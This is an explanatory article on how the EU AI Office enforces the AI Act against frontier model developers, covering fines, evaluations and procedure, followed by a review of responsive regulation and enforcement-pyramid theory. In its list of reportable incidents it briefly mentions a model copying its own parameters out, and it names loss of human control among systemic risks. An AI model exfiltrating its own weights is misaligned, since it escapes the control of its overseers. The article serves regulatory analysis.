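# Early enforcement of frontier AI model rules by a new regulator: guidance, warnings and fines

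## What must frontier developers do in the EU, and what can the AI Office do to them?

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is a European Union law that entered into force in August 2024. Most of it regulates AI products according to the risk they pose. One chapter covers the large models that many of those products run on, and the European Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces that chapter through its AI Office. Developers have had duties under the chapter since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now investigate developers, require changes to their models and fine them.

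Like every new regulator, the AI Office must therefore decide whether to start with advice, warnings or penalties, and how long to wait before moving from one to the next. The law leaves most of this decision open, though exactly how much depends on the details of the Office's powers. At least one published account gets an important detail of those powers wrong.

Three older EU laws are often cited in arguments about how the AI Office should behave. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, governs how organisations handle personal data. For the worst breaches, national authorities can impose fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines to deal with illegal content and other risks. The Commission supervises the largest of them and can fine them up to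 6% of turnover. The Digital Markets Act limits how a few very large "gatekeeper" platforms may treat rivals and business customers, and the Commission can fine them up to 10% of turnover.

### Which models and which companies

A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and companies can build it into many products. The legal definition excludes models used only for research or prototyping before release. Under the working test in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps, and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Training a small model, with about one billion parameters, takes roughly that much computation.

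A general-purpose AI model with systemic risk is among the most advanced general-purpose models and has capabilities that could cause damage on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model is in this category once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the lower figure. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. It may argue that its model is less capable than expected for that amount of compute, and the Commission then accepts or rejects the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk. "Frontier developer" here means a company that develops models with systemic risk. The Act uses the term "provider", which covers companies anywhere in the world that put such a model on the EU market.

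The AI Office has no legal personality separate from the Commission. The Act defines it as a function of the Commission and treats every reference to the AI Office as a reference to the Commission. However, the wording of the articles divides the work between them. The AI Office holds dialogues and runs evaluations, while the Commission issues formal requests and imposes fines.

### The duties and their dates

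The European Commission's *Article 53* page lists four main duties for every developer of a general-purpose model. The developer must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and provide it to the AI Office on request. It must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. And it must publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content, using the AI Office's template. Developers that release a model under a genuinely free and open licence are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model has systemic risk. Under Article 54, developers outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it.

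Frontier developers carry four more duties, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* reproduces:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level;
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack.

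According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), these risks include cyberattacks, manipulation of people, loss of human control over models, damage to fundamental rights, and disasters involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials.

These duties are broad. A developer told to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" has little idea when it has done enough, and the regulator has little basis for showing that it hasn't. The European Commission (2025) added some detail in its guidelines on the chapter. For example, reportable incidents include a serious cybersecurity breach, theft of the model's parameters, and the model copying its own parameters out. The guidelines are not binding, since only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act with authority, but the Commission has said it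 will base its enforcement on them.

Developers' duties applied from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. In its guidelines, the Commission promised fines from August 2026 for developers "who are not fully compliant on that date", which suggests that it cares about breaches still ongoing then, not ones developers had already fixed. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. The Commission does not ask them to retrain these models where that is impossible or would be a disproportionate burden, so long as they disclose and justify the gap in compliance. Frontier developers replace their models quickly, so the later deadline probably covers few of the products they now care most about.

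### The Code of Practice

Because the duties are so general, the Act provides for a Code of Practice, a voluntary document that developers can sign and follow to show that they comply. Independent experts chaired the drafting, and nearly 1,000 stakeholders took part. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, then judged the Code adequate. Most large developers have signed it.

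Signing the Code simplifies a developer's dealings with the regulator. The European Commission has said that it will focus on checking whether signatories follow the Code. A developer that doesn't sign has to show compliance by other means, for instance with a gap analysis that compares its own measures with those in the Code, and it can expect more requests for information and for access to its models. A developer may also sign only some chapters, but it then loses the benefits of signing for the rest. The Commission must also take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

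The Code gives a signatory less protection than a formal technical standard would. Once a harmonised European standard exists, complying with it will create a legal presumption that the developer meets the duties the standard covers. Adhering to the Code is only a way to demonstrate compliance, and the Commission can still find that a signatory broke the law. During the grace year, the Commission treated signatories that had not yet carried out all their commitments as acting in good faith. The FAQ that announced this leniency set August 2026 as its end date.

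Under the Code's safety and security chapter, frontier developers that sign also send the AI Office a framework describing how they manage systemic risk and a report on each model. Non-signatories send an account of how they intend to comply. The European Commission also receives the notifications and incident reports that the Act itself requires. The AI Office therefore has a fair amount of information before it makes its first formal request for more.

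### Requests for information

The lightest formal power is to request information. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the Commission may demand the documentation developers must already keep, plus any further information it needs to assess compliance. It must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, specify what it wants and set a deadline.

The Commission can fine a developer that ignores its first request for information, without sending a second, stricter demand. Article 101 lists failure to comply with an Article 91 request as a ground for a fine, along with incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. When the European Union amended the Act in July 2026, it created a two-step arrangement for certain AI products, under which the AI Office can send a "simple request", which the company is free to ignore, or a binding decision, which it must obey. Article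 91 makes no such distinction and says the developer "shall supply the information requested".

Under Article 91(4), a request for information must mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, but it need not mention the fine for not answering. A developer fined for not answering might therefore argue that it was never warned. That argument looks weak, because the duty to answer and the fine for not answering are both in the law. It would still be sensible for officials to mention both in the request.

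The Commission cannot charge a model developer a penalty that grows each day the developer fails to respond. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments when it describes how to calculate an amount, but it does not give the Commission power to impose them on model developers.

### Evaluations and access to the model

According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office may also evaluate a model itself after consulting the AI Board. It may do so if the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risk, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office. It may appoint outside experts to do the testing and demand access to the model, including its source code.

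In July 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) set out the procedural rules for evaluations and fines, including the extent of that access. The Commission can ask for the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), access to the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and alter the system's state while testers interact with it. It can ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also require the developer to switch off logging of the testers' activity, so that the developer cannot learn which questions the regulator asked. Outside experts must be independent of the developer, and the Commission checks for contracts between them going back at least 12 months.

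### Required measures and binding commitments

If the AI Office finds a problem, the Commission can require the developer to fix it. The European Commission's *Article 93* page lists what it may request: steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, measures to reduce a systemic risk, or a restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model. Although these are called requests, a developer that refuses one risks a fine.

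The first item covers Articles 53 and 54 but omits Article 55, which contains the frontier duties. To require safety measures from a frontier developer, the Commission must use the second item, which applies only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level. The third item, which includes recall, requires only that the measure be necessary and appropriate. Read literally, these provisions require more groundwork from the Commission to order a better safeguard than to order the model off the market. In practice, the general principle of proportionality would make a recall without an evaluation hard to defend.

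The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with a developer before it requests information, access or measures. The Act sets out this step, which is separate from the informal technical compliance dialogue that the AI Office has held with developers since the grace year. If a frontier developer offers changes that would reduce a systemic risk during a structured dialogue about measures, the Commission can make those commitments binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle a case by promising to change their behaviour, without a finding of guilt.

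Christoph also describes the three powers as designed to escalate in sequence, but only some steps depend on earlier ones. The AI Office can evaluate a model for compliance only when it lacks enough information, and the Commission can require safety measures only after an evaluation. But every dialogue is optional, and the Commission can fine an infringement without first requesting any measure. The order resembles the enforcement pyramid of regulatory theory, with persuasion at the base and severe penalties at the top, but the AI Office may start above the base.

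### How large a fine can be

The European Commission's *Article 101* page gives four grounds for a fine. The developer must, intentionally or negligently, have infringed the relevant provisions of the Act, failed to answer a request for information properly, failed to carry out a required measure, or failed to give access for an evaluation. One ceiling covers all four: 3% of worldwide annual turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. With turnover *T*, the ceiling is

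max(0.03 × *T*, €15 million).

The maximum fine is the higher of €15 million and 3% of annual turnover. A hypothetical developer with a turnover of €100 million could therefore be fined up to €15 million, or 15% of its turnover, while one with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the maximum stays at €15 million, so it is largest relative to turnover for the smallest developers. For most other fines under the Act, the maximum for small companies is the lower of the fixed amount and the percentage, but Article 101 has no such rule.

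Christoph gives a lower ceiling, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for developers that ignore a request for information or refuse access. The text of Article 101 does not support this. The mistake probably comes from a separate tier of fines, which the European Commission describes as covering misleading information supplied to national authorities and to the bodies that certify AI products. The larger developer would risk €200 million for refusing to cooperate on Christoph's figures, but it risks €600 million under Article 101, the same as for breaking the substantive rules. It therefore could not lower its maximum fine by withholding evidence of a worse breach.

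The Commission does not have to impose fines close to these maximums. It must weigh the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement and keep the fine proportionate. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

### From opening a case to imposing the fine

Under the European Commission's procedural rules, a fining case starts when the Commission opens proceedings. The Commission can use its powers to request information, access and measures before then, so a long investigation may precede any formal case. A complaint can also prompt a case. Companies that build products on someone else's model may report a breach by its developer, and the Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) opened two days before the enforcement powers began.

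Before it fines anyone, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings. The developer then has at least 21 days to reply in writing, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes of evidence. It can see the Commission's file only at this stage. The developer receives the documents that the findings mention, with other firms' business secrets blacked out. A small number of named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may normally see the rest without redactions, under terms that forbid them to pass it on to the developer. Neither the developer nor these advisers may see the Commission's internal documents.

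If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it closes the case by a formal decision. It can reopen the case if required measures turn out not to work, if the developer breaks its binding commitments or gave misleading information, or if the systemic risk changes significantly. The power to reopen matters for broken commitments because Article 101 does not expressly include them among its four grounds for a fine. To fine a developer for breaking one, the Commission would have to treat the breach as a failure to carry out a required measure, or go back and prove the original infringement.

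Time limits put little pressure on the Commission, which can talk to a developer for years without losing the power to fine it for the original breach. The Commission has five years from the breach to impose a fine, or five years from the end of a continuing breach. Each investigative step restarts the five years, up to a maximum of ten years in total, not counting time spent in court. If a developer fails to publish its training summary until 1 February 2027, for example, the Commission has until February 2032 to fine it. A request for information about the matter in January 2030 would move the deadline to January 2035, and further steps could extend it to February 2037. Once a fine is final, the Commission has another five years to collect it.

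The Commission may order interim measures before it even opens proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It needs only a *prima facie* finding, meaning that an infringement appears likely at first sight, and the measures can include keeping a model off the market. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents large technology companies, objected that this provision goes beyond what the Act allows, but the Commission kept it in the text it adopted.

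The objection has some force. An implementing regulation may fill in the details of a law but may not add new powers to it. The two articles this regulation is based on authorise arrangements for evaluations and procedural safeguards for fines, and an emergency order to withhold a model is hard to classify as either. But Article 93 already lets the Commission restrict or recall a model, so the new provision arguably changes the timing and the standard of proof more than the outcome. If a developer challenged an order, the Court of Justice would have to decide. Until then, the emergency order is the AI Office's fastest tool but has the weakest legal basis, and Article 101 contains no separate fine for disobeying one.

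### Where a warning fits in

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that tracks AI policy, lists "issuing warnings" among the AI Office's functions, but Articles 91 to 93 and 101 of the Act contain no such step. Warnings do appear in Article 99, which covers the penalties that member states set for other infringements.

The AI Office can still warn a developer, if a warning means any notice, formal or informal, that the regulator has seen a breach and will penalise it unless the developer corrects it. It can give such a warning in several ways, which differ in how formal they are and in whether they restart the five-year time limit for penalising the breach.

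| Step | Required before a fine? | Restarts the five-year clock? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical compliance dialogue | No | Unclear; the rules do not list it |
| Invitation to a structured dialogue | No | Yes |
| Request for information | No | Yes |
| Request for access to a model | No | Yes |
| Request for measures | No | Yes, as a step in an investigation |
| Opening of proceedings | Yes, in effect | Yes |
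| Preliminary findings | Yes | Yes, as a step in proceedings |

A request for information is barely a warning, since the Commission may send one as a routine check without suspecting anything. A request for measures is closest to a warning in the ordinary sense, because the developer learns what the Commission wants changed and faces a fine if it refuses. Preliminary findings are the only warning that every fined developer is certain to get, but they arrive only after the Commission has built its case.

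In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, an answer on its help site, the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues "a first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where dialogue is not sufficient. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) says it is hard to predict how the AI Office will use those powers, and notes that the European Data Protection Board and the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights have both called for strong enforcement. The dialogues are the least formal step in the table, and the Act does not regulate them. A developer that hears a concern in one may not be able to tell whether it is a friendly question or a last chance to avoid formal action.

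### Powers over products as well as models

An amendment, Regulation 2026/1744, expanded the AI Office's responsibilities on 27 July 2026, just before its enforcement powers began (CADE, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, 2026). The AI Office now has sole responsibility for AI systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots, when the same company or corporate group makes both the product and the general-purpose model inside it. It also supervises AI systems that form part of very large platforms and search engines under the Digital Services Act. National authorities remain responsible for some areas, including AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and AI used by police, border agencies and courts.

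A frontier developer that sells its own chatbot is therefore subject to two sets of AI Office powers, and the newer set, which covers products, is stronger in several respects. For products, the AI Office can inspect business premises, seal records and question staff. It can accept binding commitments on any breach, whereas commitments for models must address a systemic risk. It can also impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a company fails to comply, and recover the cost of an investigation from a company that broke the rules.

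It must also publish its decisions on products, including the company's name and any penalty. For fines on models, Article 101 requires only that the Commission inform the AI Board as appropriate. The Commission would probably announce a large fine anyway, as it does under its other digital laws. But it might not announce smaller steps, and these cannot influence other developers who never hear about them.

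## What order of enforcement does responsive regulation recommend, and has it worked?

Responsive regulation is the best-known theory about the order in which a regulator should use its sanctions. It recommends that a regulator start with persuasion, escalate to penalties if a firm won't cooperate, and ease off once the firm cooperates. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) gave the theory its name and standard form. Ian Ayres is an American lawyer and economist, and John Braithwaite is an Australian criminologist who had spent years interviewing executives and watching inspectors at work, mostly in coal mines, drug companies and nursing homes.

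Ayres and Braithwaite wanted to settle an old dispute between academics and regulators. Most academics who studied regulation thought companies obey only when they fear punishment, while most regulators thought gentle persuasion works. In Ayres and Braithwaite's view, both sides were right about some firms some of the time, and the useful question was when to punish and when to persuade.

### The enforcement pyramid

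Responsive regulation ranks sanctions in a pyramid, with the mildest at the base. In the main example, which would suit workplace safety or nursing homes, the regulator first tries to persuade the firm. If that fails, it sends a warning letter, then imposes a civil fine, then prosecutes, then suspends the firm's licence, and finally revokes it. The width of each layer shows how often the regulator uses it, so most enforcement is persuasion and very little happens at the top. The steps vary from one field to another. The theory requires only that there are several, that each is harsher and rarer than the one below, and that firms can see the regulator is willing to escalate.

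A second pyramid applies to a whole industry. Self-regulation is at the base. The next level is "enforced self-regulation", in which firms write their own rules, the state approves them, and the state steps in when a firm fails to enforce them on itself. The top two levels are conventional detailed regulation, first with discretion over whether to punish and then without it. An industry that abuses a light regime may get a heavier one, and this political threat gives its trade association a reason to pressure members who misbehave. The EU's Code of Practice, under which developers write their own risk frameworks, belongs somewhere in the lower half of this pyramid.

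### Why start with persuasion, and why not stop there

Persuasion costs less than litigation, so a regulator that tries it first can cover more firms. Ayres and Braithwaite write that a mining inspectorate that prefers punishment "will spend more time in court than in mines". Persuasion also brings in information. Braithwaite often saw mine safety directors and heads of nursing take an inspector aside, point out a hazard that head office had refused to pay to fix, and ask the inspector to insist on a fix. Staff are much less likely to do this for an inspector who arrives looking for someone to prosecute. Where technology changes faster than the rules, the regulator may have no precise rule to enforce and has to persuade firms to follow the purpose of the law instead.

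Ayres and Braithwaite spend most time on an argument about motives. Executives want to make money, but many also want to obey the law and do their jobs well. Braithwaite saw profit-making nursing homes agree to costly changes in places where the authorities never prosecuted anyone. If inspectors treat such executives as crooks, the executives take offence and may stop doing things that no inspector could force them to do. Firms that feel insulted also teach each other how to resist. They look for loopholes, regulators write more detailed rules to close them, and the rulebook grows without making anyone safer.

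Firms that care mainly about money will exploit a regulator that only persuades. Chester Bowles, who ran price controls in the United States during the Second World War, thought that 20% of firms would obey any rule and 5% would try to evade it. The other 75% would probably obey too, but only if the threat to punish the 5% was credible. These numbers are one official's impression, but they help explain why penalties matter even to firms that never receive one. An honest firm wants to know that its competitors aren't getting ahead by cheating.

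Forgiveness gives a firm that has broken the rules a reason to stop, because the firm gains nothing from reform if the regulator keeps punishing it. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore reject repeated punishment for a single lapse, which would also make the regulator look unjust to firms that now comply. The regulator can still remember the lapse. They compare this to American politicians who fight hard in a primary and make peace afterwards, but remember who turned out to be untrustworthy.

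### Why keep a severe sanction in reserve

The theory claims that the harsher a regulator's top sanction is, the less often it will need to punish anyone. A firm that ignores friendly advice can see that continued refusal leads to that sanction, so it settles early. Ayres and Braithwaite call such a regulator a "benign big gun".

A severe sanction does not work well alone. If a broadcasting regulator can only take a television station off the air, stations know it will never do that over a minor breach, so they can safely ignore the threat. Intermediate steps give the regulator a credible next step. They also discourage delay. A firm that expects to bargain with its regulator gains by holding out, since it postpones the cost of complying and may win concessions, but rising penalties and more frequent inspections can cancel that gain.

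The regulator is also supposed to keep its harshest penalties in the background. The support for this comes from psychology, where more than 50 studies had found that people who feel controlled by rewards, deadlines or surveillance often lose motivation once the control is gone. Many of the experiments were on children and students, so they are weak evidence about how companies behave. Ayres and Braithwaite cite OSHA, the American workplace safety regulator, as an example of the opposite approach. It constantly issued small fines, which annoyed firms, and had no serious threat behind them.

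Their direct evidence for the big gun was thin. A study of 96 Australian regulators, which Braithwaite had co-written, found a group with enormous powers that they almost never used, including the central bank and the regulators of drug safety. But the study couldn't measure whether these agencies achieved more than the others. An agency may rarely use its powers because the threat of them is enough to make companies comply, or because it is timid.

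Firms' beliefs about a regulator's power may matter more than the power itself. British water pollution inspectors, whose cases led to trivial fines, got results by playing up the humiliation of appearing in court. That kind of bluff works only until a firm litigates. A regulator with real but unused powers faces a similar risk, because losing its first big case would weaken it in every later negotiation. Ayres and Braithwaite suggest that one well-chosen victory over a powerful company could support years of persuasion. In *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory*, Braithwaite (2014) later qualified the claim that a tough peak pushes enforcement down to the base of the pyramid, because violence at the peak can be counterproductive, but this qualification has little bearing on fines.

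### Who watches the regulator

The conditions that help a regulator and an industry cooperate also help the industry capture the regulator, so that it starts to serve the firms it supervises. In the Australian study, agencies were less likely to prosecute when they supervised few companies in a single industry, sent the same inspectors back to the same firms, and hired many inspectors from that industry. The data cannot show whether this reflects healthy cooperation, capture or both. The usual protections against capture, such as rotating inspectors and limiting their discretion, also make cooperation harder.

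Ayres and Braithwaite propose adding a third party to the relationship between regulator and firm, an arrangement they call tripartism. The state would give a public interest group all the information the regulator has, a place in the regulator's negotiations with the firm, and the same right to sue or prosecute. Their simplest example is an elected union safety representative who accompanies the inspector, receives the report, and can bring a case if the inspector doesn't. Firms might capture the group too, so rival groups must be able to see what it agreed to and compete for its place. Ayres and Braithwaite acknowledge that the case for tripartism is theoretical. The AI Act does not go nearly as far, since neither the companies that can complain about a developer nor the scientific panel has a right to sit in on the AI Office's dialogues.

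### Braithwaite's restatement

Many regulators adopted the pyramid and ignored the rest of the book. In a 2011 essay, *The Essence of Responsive Regulation*, Braithwaite reduced the theory to nine principles, most of which concern how officials should talk to firms. Officials should listen, treat resistance fairly, praise commitment, and signal, without making threats, that they can escalate. *Responsive regulation*, a summary on Braithwaite's website, calls this flexible listening more fundamental than the pyramid. He also added a pyramid of supports, which rewards firms for exceeding the standard so that they help raise the performance of laggards. *Responsive Regulation and Developing Economics* (Braithwaite, 2005) suggests that regulators too weak to escalate alone against powerful corporations enlist non-governmental organisations and private enforcement.

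The theory has always allowed exceptions to the presumption of starting at the base. The 1992 book gives the example of a customs offender in a foreign country who will never deal with the same regulator again. Persuasion is useless there because a profit-seeking firm will cheat every time, but punishing every such offender is so expensive that the state can afford it only for the most serious offences. Some managers resist both advice and penalties even when it ruins them, so the regulator has to take away their licence or otherwise stop the activity. The theory also implies a third exception, because a regulator cannot wait for persuasion to fail if the breach could do grave harm in the meantime.

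### Tit-for-tat as a game

So far the argument relies heavily on executives having a conscience. The political scientist Scholz dropped that assumption in *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* (1984). He modelled a firm that wants only to minimise its costs and asked when it would still cooperate.

His example is a factory that pollutes the air. In each round, the firm either complies with the spirit of the rules or evades them. The regulator either cooperates by being flexible about technical details or punishes by enforcing every rule to the letter. The table gives the firm's yearly cost and, for the regulator, the amount of pollution removed.

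| | Regulator cooperates | Regulator punishes |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | $2 million; 100 tons | $4 million; 125 tons |
| Firm evades | $1 million; 50 tons | $3 million; 75 tons |

Scholz drew two of these outcomes from real disputes in California. In one, the firm and the regulator agreed to change the production process, which cut emissions more than the legally required equipment would have and cost less. In the other, they fought for years before the firm installed the smallest device the law allowed. The other two outcomes are hypothetical, and the dollar figures are rough estimates.

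If the game is played once, cooperation fails. Whatever the other side does, the firm saves $1 million by evading and the regulator removes 25 more tons by punishing. The firm therefore ends up paying $3 million and the regulator removes 75 tons, though both would prefer $2 million and 100 tons. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Repetition changes the result if the regulator plays tit-for-tat: it cooperates in the first round and afterwards copies whatever the firm did in the round before. Evasion now saves the firm $1 million today but brings punishment tomorrow. Whether that is worth it depends on how much the firm cares about tomorrow, which Scholz measures with a number *w* between 0 and 1. A cost of $1 million in the next round counts as *w* million now. Against a tit-for-tat regulator, the firm's total cost in millions of dollars is then

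- 2 / (1 − *w*) if it always complies;
- 1 + 3*w* / (1 − *w*) if it always evades;
- (1 + 4*w*) / (1 − *w*²) if it evades and complies by turns.

| Firm's strategy | *w* = 0.8 | *w* = 0.5 | *w* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always comply | 10.0 | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| Always evade | 13.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Alternate | 11.7 | 4.0 | 3.1 |

A firm minimizes its costs by complying if *w* is above 0.5 and by evading if it is below; at 0.5 it is indifferent. If neither constant evasion nor alternating between evasion and compliance beats cooperation against tit-for-tat, no other strategy does. Scholz put the cost of capital for an average industrial company at about 20%, which gives a *w* of roughly 0.8, so most firms in his example should comply.

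The general condition uses four payoffs, which are the firm's costs written as negative numbers. Let *t* be the payoff from evading a cooperative regulator (−1), *r* from mutual cooperation (−2), *p* from mutual hostility (−3), and *s* from complying while the regulator punishes (−4). Cooperation pays, including for a firm that evaded last time and is thinking of reforming, if

*w* > max[ (*t* − *r*) / (*r* − *s*), (*p* − *s*) / (*t* − *p*) ].

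The second fraction is about forgiveness. A reforming firm has to comply for one round while the regulator still punishes it, which costs the firm $4 million, before its cost falls back to $2 million. If the regulator kept punishing for longer, fewer firms would think reform worthwhile.

The condition depends only on differences between payoffs, which also qualifies the argument for the big gun. Adding the same expected fine to all four outcomes would not change the threshold, so a high maximum fine encourages cooperation only insofar as it widens the gap between what cooperative and evasive firms expect to pay. In another of Scholz's examples, the threshold starts at 0.67. It drops to 0.24 if firms that comply get smaller penalties and a cooperative regulator penalises less. It drops to 0.23 if there are no penalties at all but a cooperative regulator's flexibility saves firms 10% of their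 costs, which suggests that rewarding compliant firms can work about as well as threatening evasive ones.

### What breaks cooperation

Firms with short horizons will evade the rules. A company close to bankruptcy cares little about next year's inspection, and so does one that doubts the inspection will happen. Since *w* is the firm's discount factor multiplied by the chance of another encounter, a discount factor of 0.8 and a 60% chance give a *w* of 0.48, just below the threshold in the pollution example.

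Breaches that the regulator can't see do similar damage. Scholz represents this by making each round last as long as the regulator needs to find out what the firm did. If that takes two years, *w* falls from 0.8 to 0.64. On the same arithmetic, it is 0.51 at three years and 0.41 at four, by which point the firm does better by evading. If the regulator never finds out, the firm gains by cheating. Agencies in this position tend to judge firms by things they can see, such as managers' attitudes, which can mislead them.

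Tit-for-tat fails if the regulator cannot use its sanctions. Suppose courts or politicians are so lenient that a hostile relationship costs the firm $1.9 million a year instead of $3 million. That is less than the $2 million it pays to cooperate, so it will evade the rules however much it cares about the future.

Politics can also distort the regulator's own choices. If industry support for gentle enforcement is worth more to the agency than preventing 25 tons of pollution, the agency will always be gentle and the firm will always evade, which is capture again. Strong pressure from campaigners can instead lead the agency to punish everyone, so firms gain nothing by cooperating. Cooperation also collapses if the regulator keeps raising its demands on the most helpful firms.

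These difficulties are greater for new regulators, because firms haven't yet learned that they benefit from cooperating and the regulator hasn't learned what it can reasonably ask. Scholz expected that even a regulator with the right strategy might spend its early years mostly punishing, until hostile firms noticed that cooperative competitors were doing better. He also thought a tough reputation might be critical when a rule is new, a possibility economists have explored further with models of reputation. This is in some tension with the advice to begin softly, although a tit-for-tat regulator can build a tough reputation by responding quickly to early evasion, without punishing firms before they evade.

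### Direct tests of the theory

It is hard to say what would count as a test of responsive regulation. Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (3)* (2020) points out that many regulators escalate without applying the theory as it was conceived, so their failures don't necessarily count against it. By the same logic, their successes don't necessarily support it.

Toni Makkai and Braithwaite ran the earliest tests, in Australian nursing homes. They interviewed the managers of 410 homes around 1990 and compared their answers with inspectors' ratings of how well each home complied. The managers' estimates of the chance and size of penalties explained very little of the differences in compliance, and the inspectors' manner mattered more. Homes improved by their next inspection if the team had made its disapproval clear while treating staff with respect, and got worse if the team had humiliated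 staff. In a further analysis, threats deterred calm managers but backfired with those who were quick to anger.

These results support the psychology behind the theory more than its sequence of sanctions. Inspectors rarely punished the homes, so the study mostly compares better and worse ways for inspectors to behave at the base of the pyramid. It also wasn't an experiment, and one of its authors had invented the theory.

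*Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement* (Nielsen and Parker, 2009) came closer to testing the sequence. It used a survey of 999 large Australian businesses to study those that the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) had investigated. These firms described how the ACCC had treated them at each stage and how they had responded. The study measured two versions of the theory, a tit-for-tat version in which the regulator's severity follows the firm's conduct and a "restorative" version that puts dialogue and repair first.

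They found little tit-for-tat enforcement in practice. Where it did occur, there was a little evidence that it improved firms' behaviour, but not their attitudes. There was clearer evidence that the restorative version improved attitudes, but none that it improved behaviour. This is a problem for Ayres and Braithwaite, who expected one strategy to achieve both. The evidence is too limited to refute them, though, because the firms were reporting on themselves and few had experienced the treatment in question.

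Parker and Nielsen reported a more favourable result in *The Fels Effect*, a companion article about the ACCC. Firms that saw the ACCC only as a threat had somewhat better systems for managing compliance, while those that saw it as both strong and fair had better systems and better attitudes. But only a minority saw it that way, and their good attitudes may have come first, because a firm that already takes the law seriously is more likely to think well of its enforcer.

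Peter Mascini and Eelco van Wijk (2009) used surveys and qualitative research at the Dutch food and consumer product safety authority to study whether inspectors can carry out the strategy. Inspectors differed in how strictly they would treat a business even when the researchers held the circumstances constant. Businesses also often interpreted the inspectors' approach differently from how the inspectors meant it. Tit-for-tat depends on firms understanding that they are punished for their own conduct. They won't make that connection if severity depends on which inspector visits or if they mistake advice for a threat.

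Braithwaite's website cites newer work as evidence that responsive regulation is effective, including a 2016 review of research on deterring corporate crime by Natalie Schell-Busey and colleagues. They found that single measures, such as a new law or a penalty, had little consistent effect, while combinations did better. That is a good reason for a regulator to have a range of tools, but it doesn't show which to use first. Neither do the other studies, since none of them compared similar firms under a regulator that began with persuasion and one that began with fines. The case for the sequence still depends mainly on Scholz's model and Braithwaite's fieldwork.

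### The compliance trap

Christine Parker, who co-wrote the ACCC studies, raised a different difficulty in *The "Compliance" Trap* (2006). She studied how the ACCC enforced the law against cartels, in which competitors secretly fix prices. Fines alone often fail to deter cartels, because the profits are large and the chance of discovery is small. The ACCC therefore tried to convince business that cartels were morally wrong. But many business people saw price-fixing as a technical offence, resented being treated as wrongdoers, and complained to politicians that the regulator was unfair.

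The regulator then has no good option. If it drops the moral message, firms treat fines as a cost of doing business, but if it insists on the message without political support, it provokes a backlash in which it may lose some of its powers. Escalation makes matters worse because firms see each new penalty as further proof of persecution.

One reply is that the pyramid reduces the resentment, because a firm that has already received advice and a warning has less reason to call the fine unfair. This probably helps with firms that accept the rule and dispute only the penalty, but it does little for firms that think the rule itself is wrong. Parker concluded that regulators cannot solve this problem alone, because the law's moral standing depends on politics. *Consequences of tit-for-tat enforcement* (2019) offers the related hypothesis that tit-for-tat is likely to work only where the law matches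 the moral views of the people under it. This requires them to support what the law says, respect the legislator's authority, and agree with the law about when someone deserves blame. If the hypothesis is right, a regulator should spend some of its early effort arguing for the rules.

### "Really responsive" regulation

Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really responsive regulation*, argue that the pyramid focuses too narrowly on whether the firm cooperates. They say a regulator should also consider how the firm thinks and operates, what the regulator's own institutional setting allows, how its different tools interact, whether the regime as a whole is working, and how all of these change over time. They illustrate this with British fisheries, where the responsible department deployed its inspectors inflexibly and struggled to detect illegal catches, which limited what any sequence of sanctions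 could achieve.

They also doubt that climbing one step at a time is always wise. A firm may break the rules because it is incompetent or under pressure from competitors, and a harsher penalty fixes neither problem. Moving back down can be difficult once a prosecution has damaged the relationship. Where a single breach could be catastrophic, the regulator should start with a tougher measure. Tit-for-tat has the same weakness. One of its advantages is that a persistent cheat can exploit the regulator only once, but that is much less reassuring when the loss is a disaster than when it is 50 tons of pollution.

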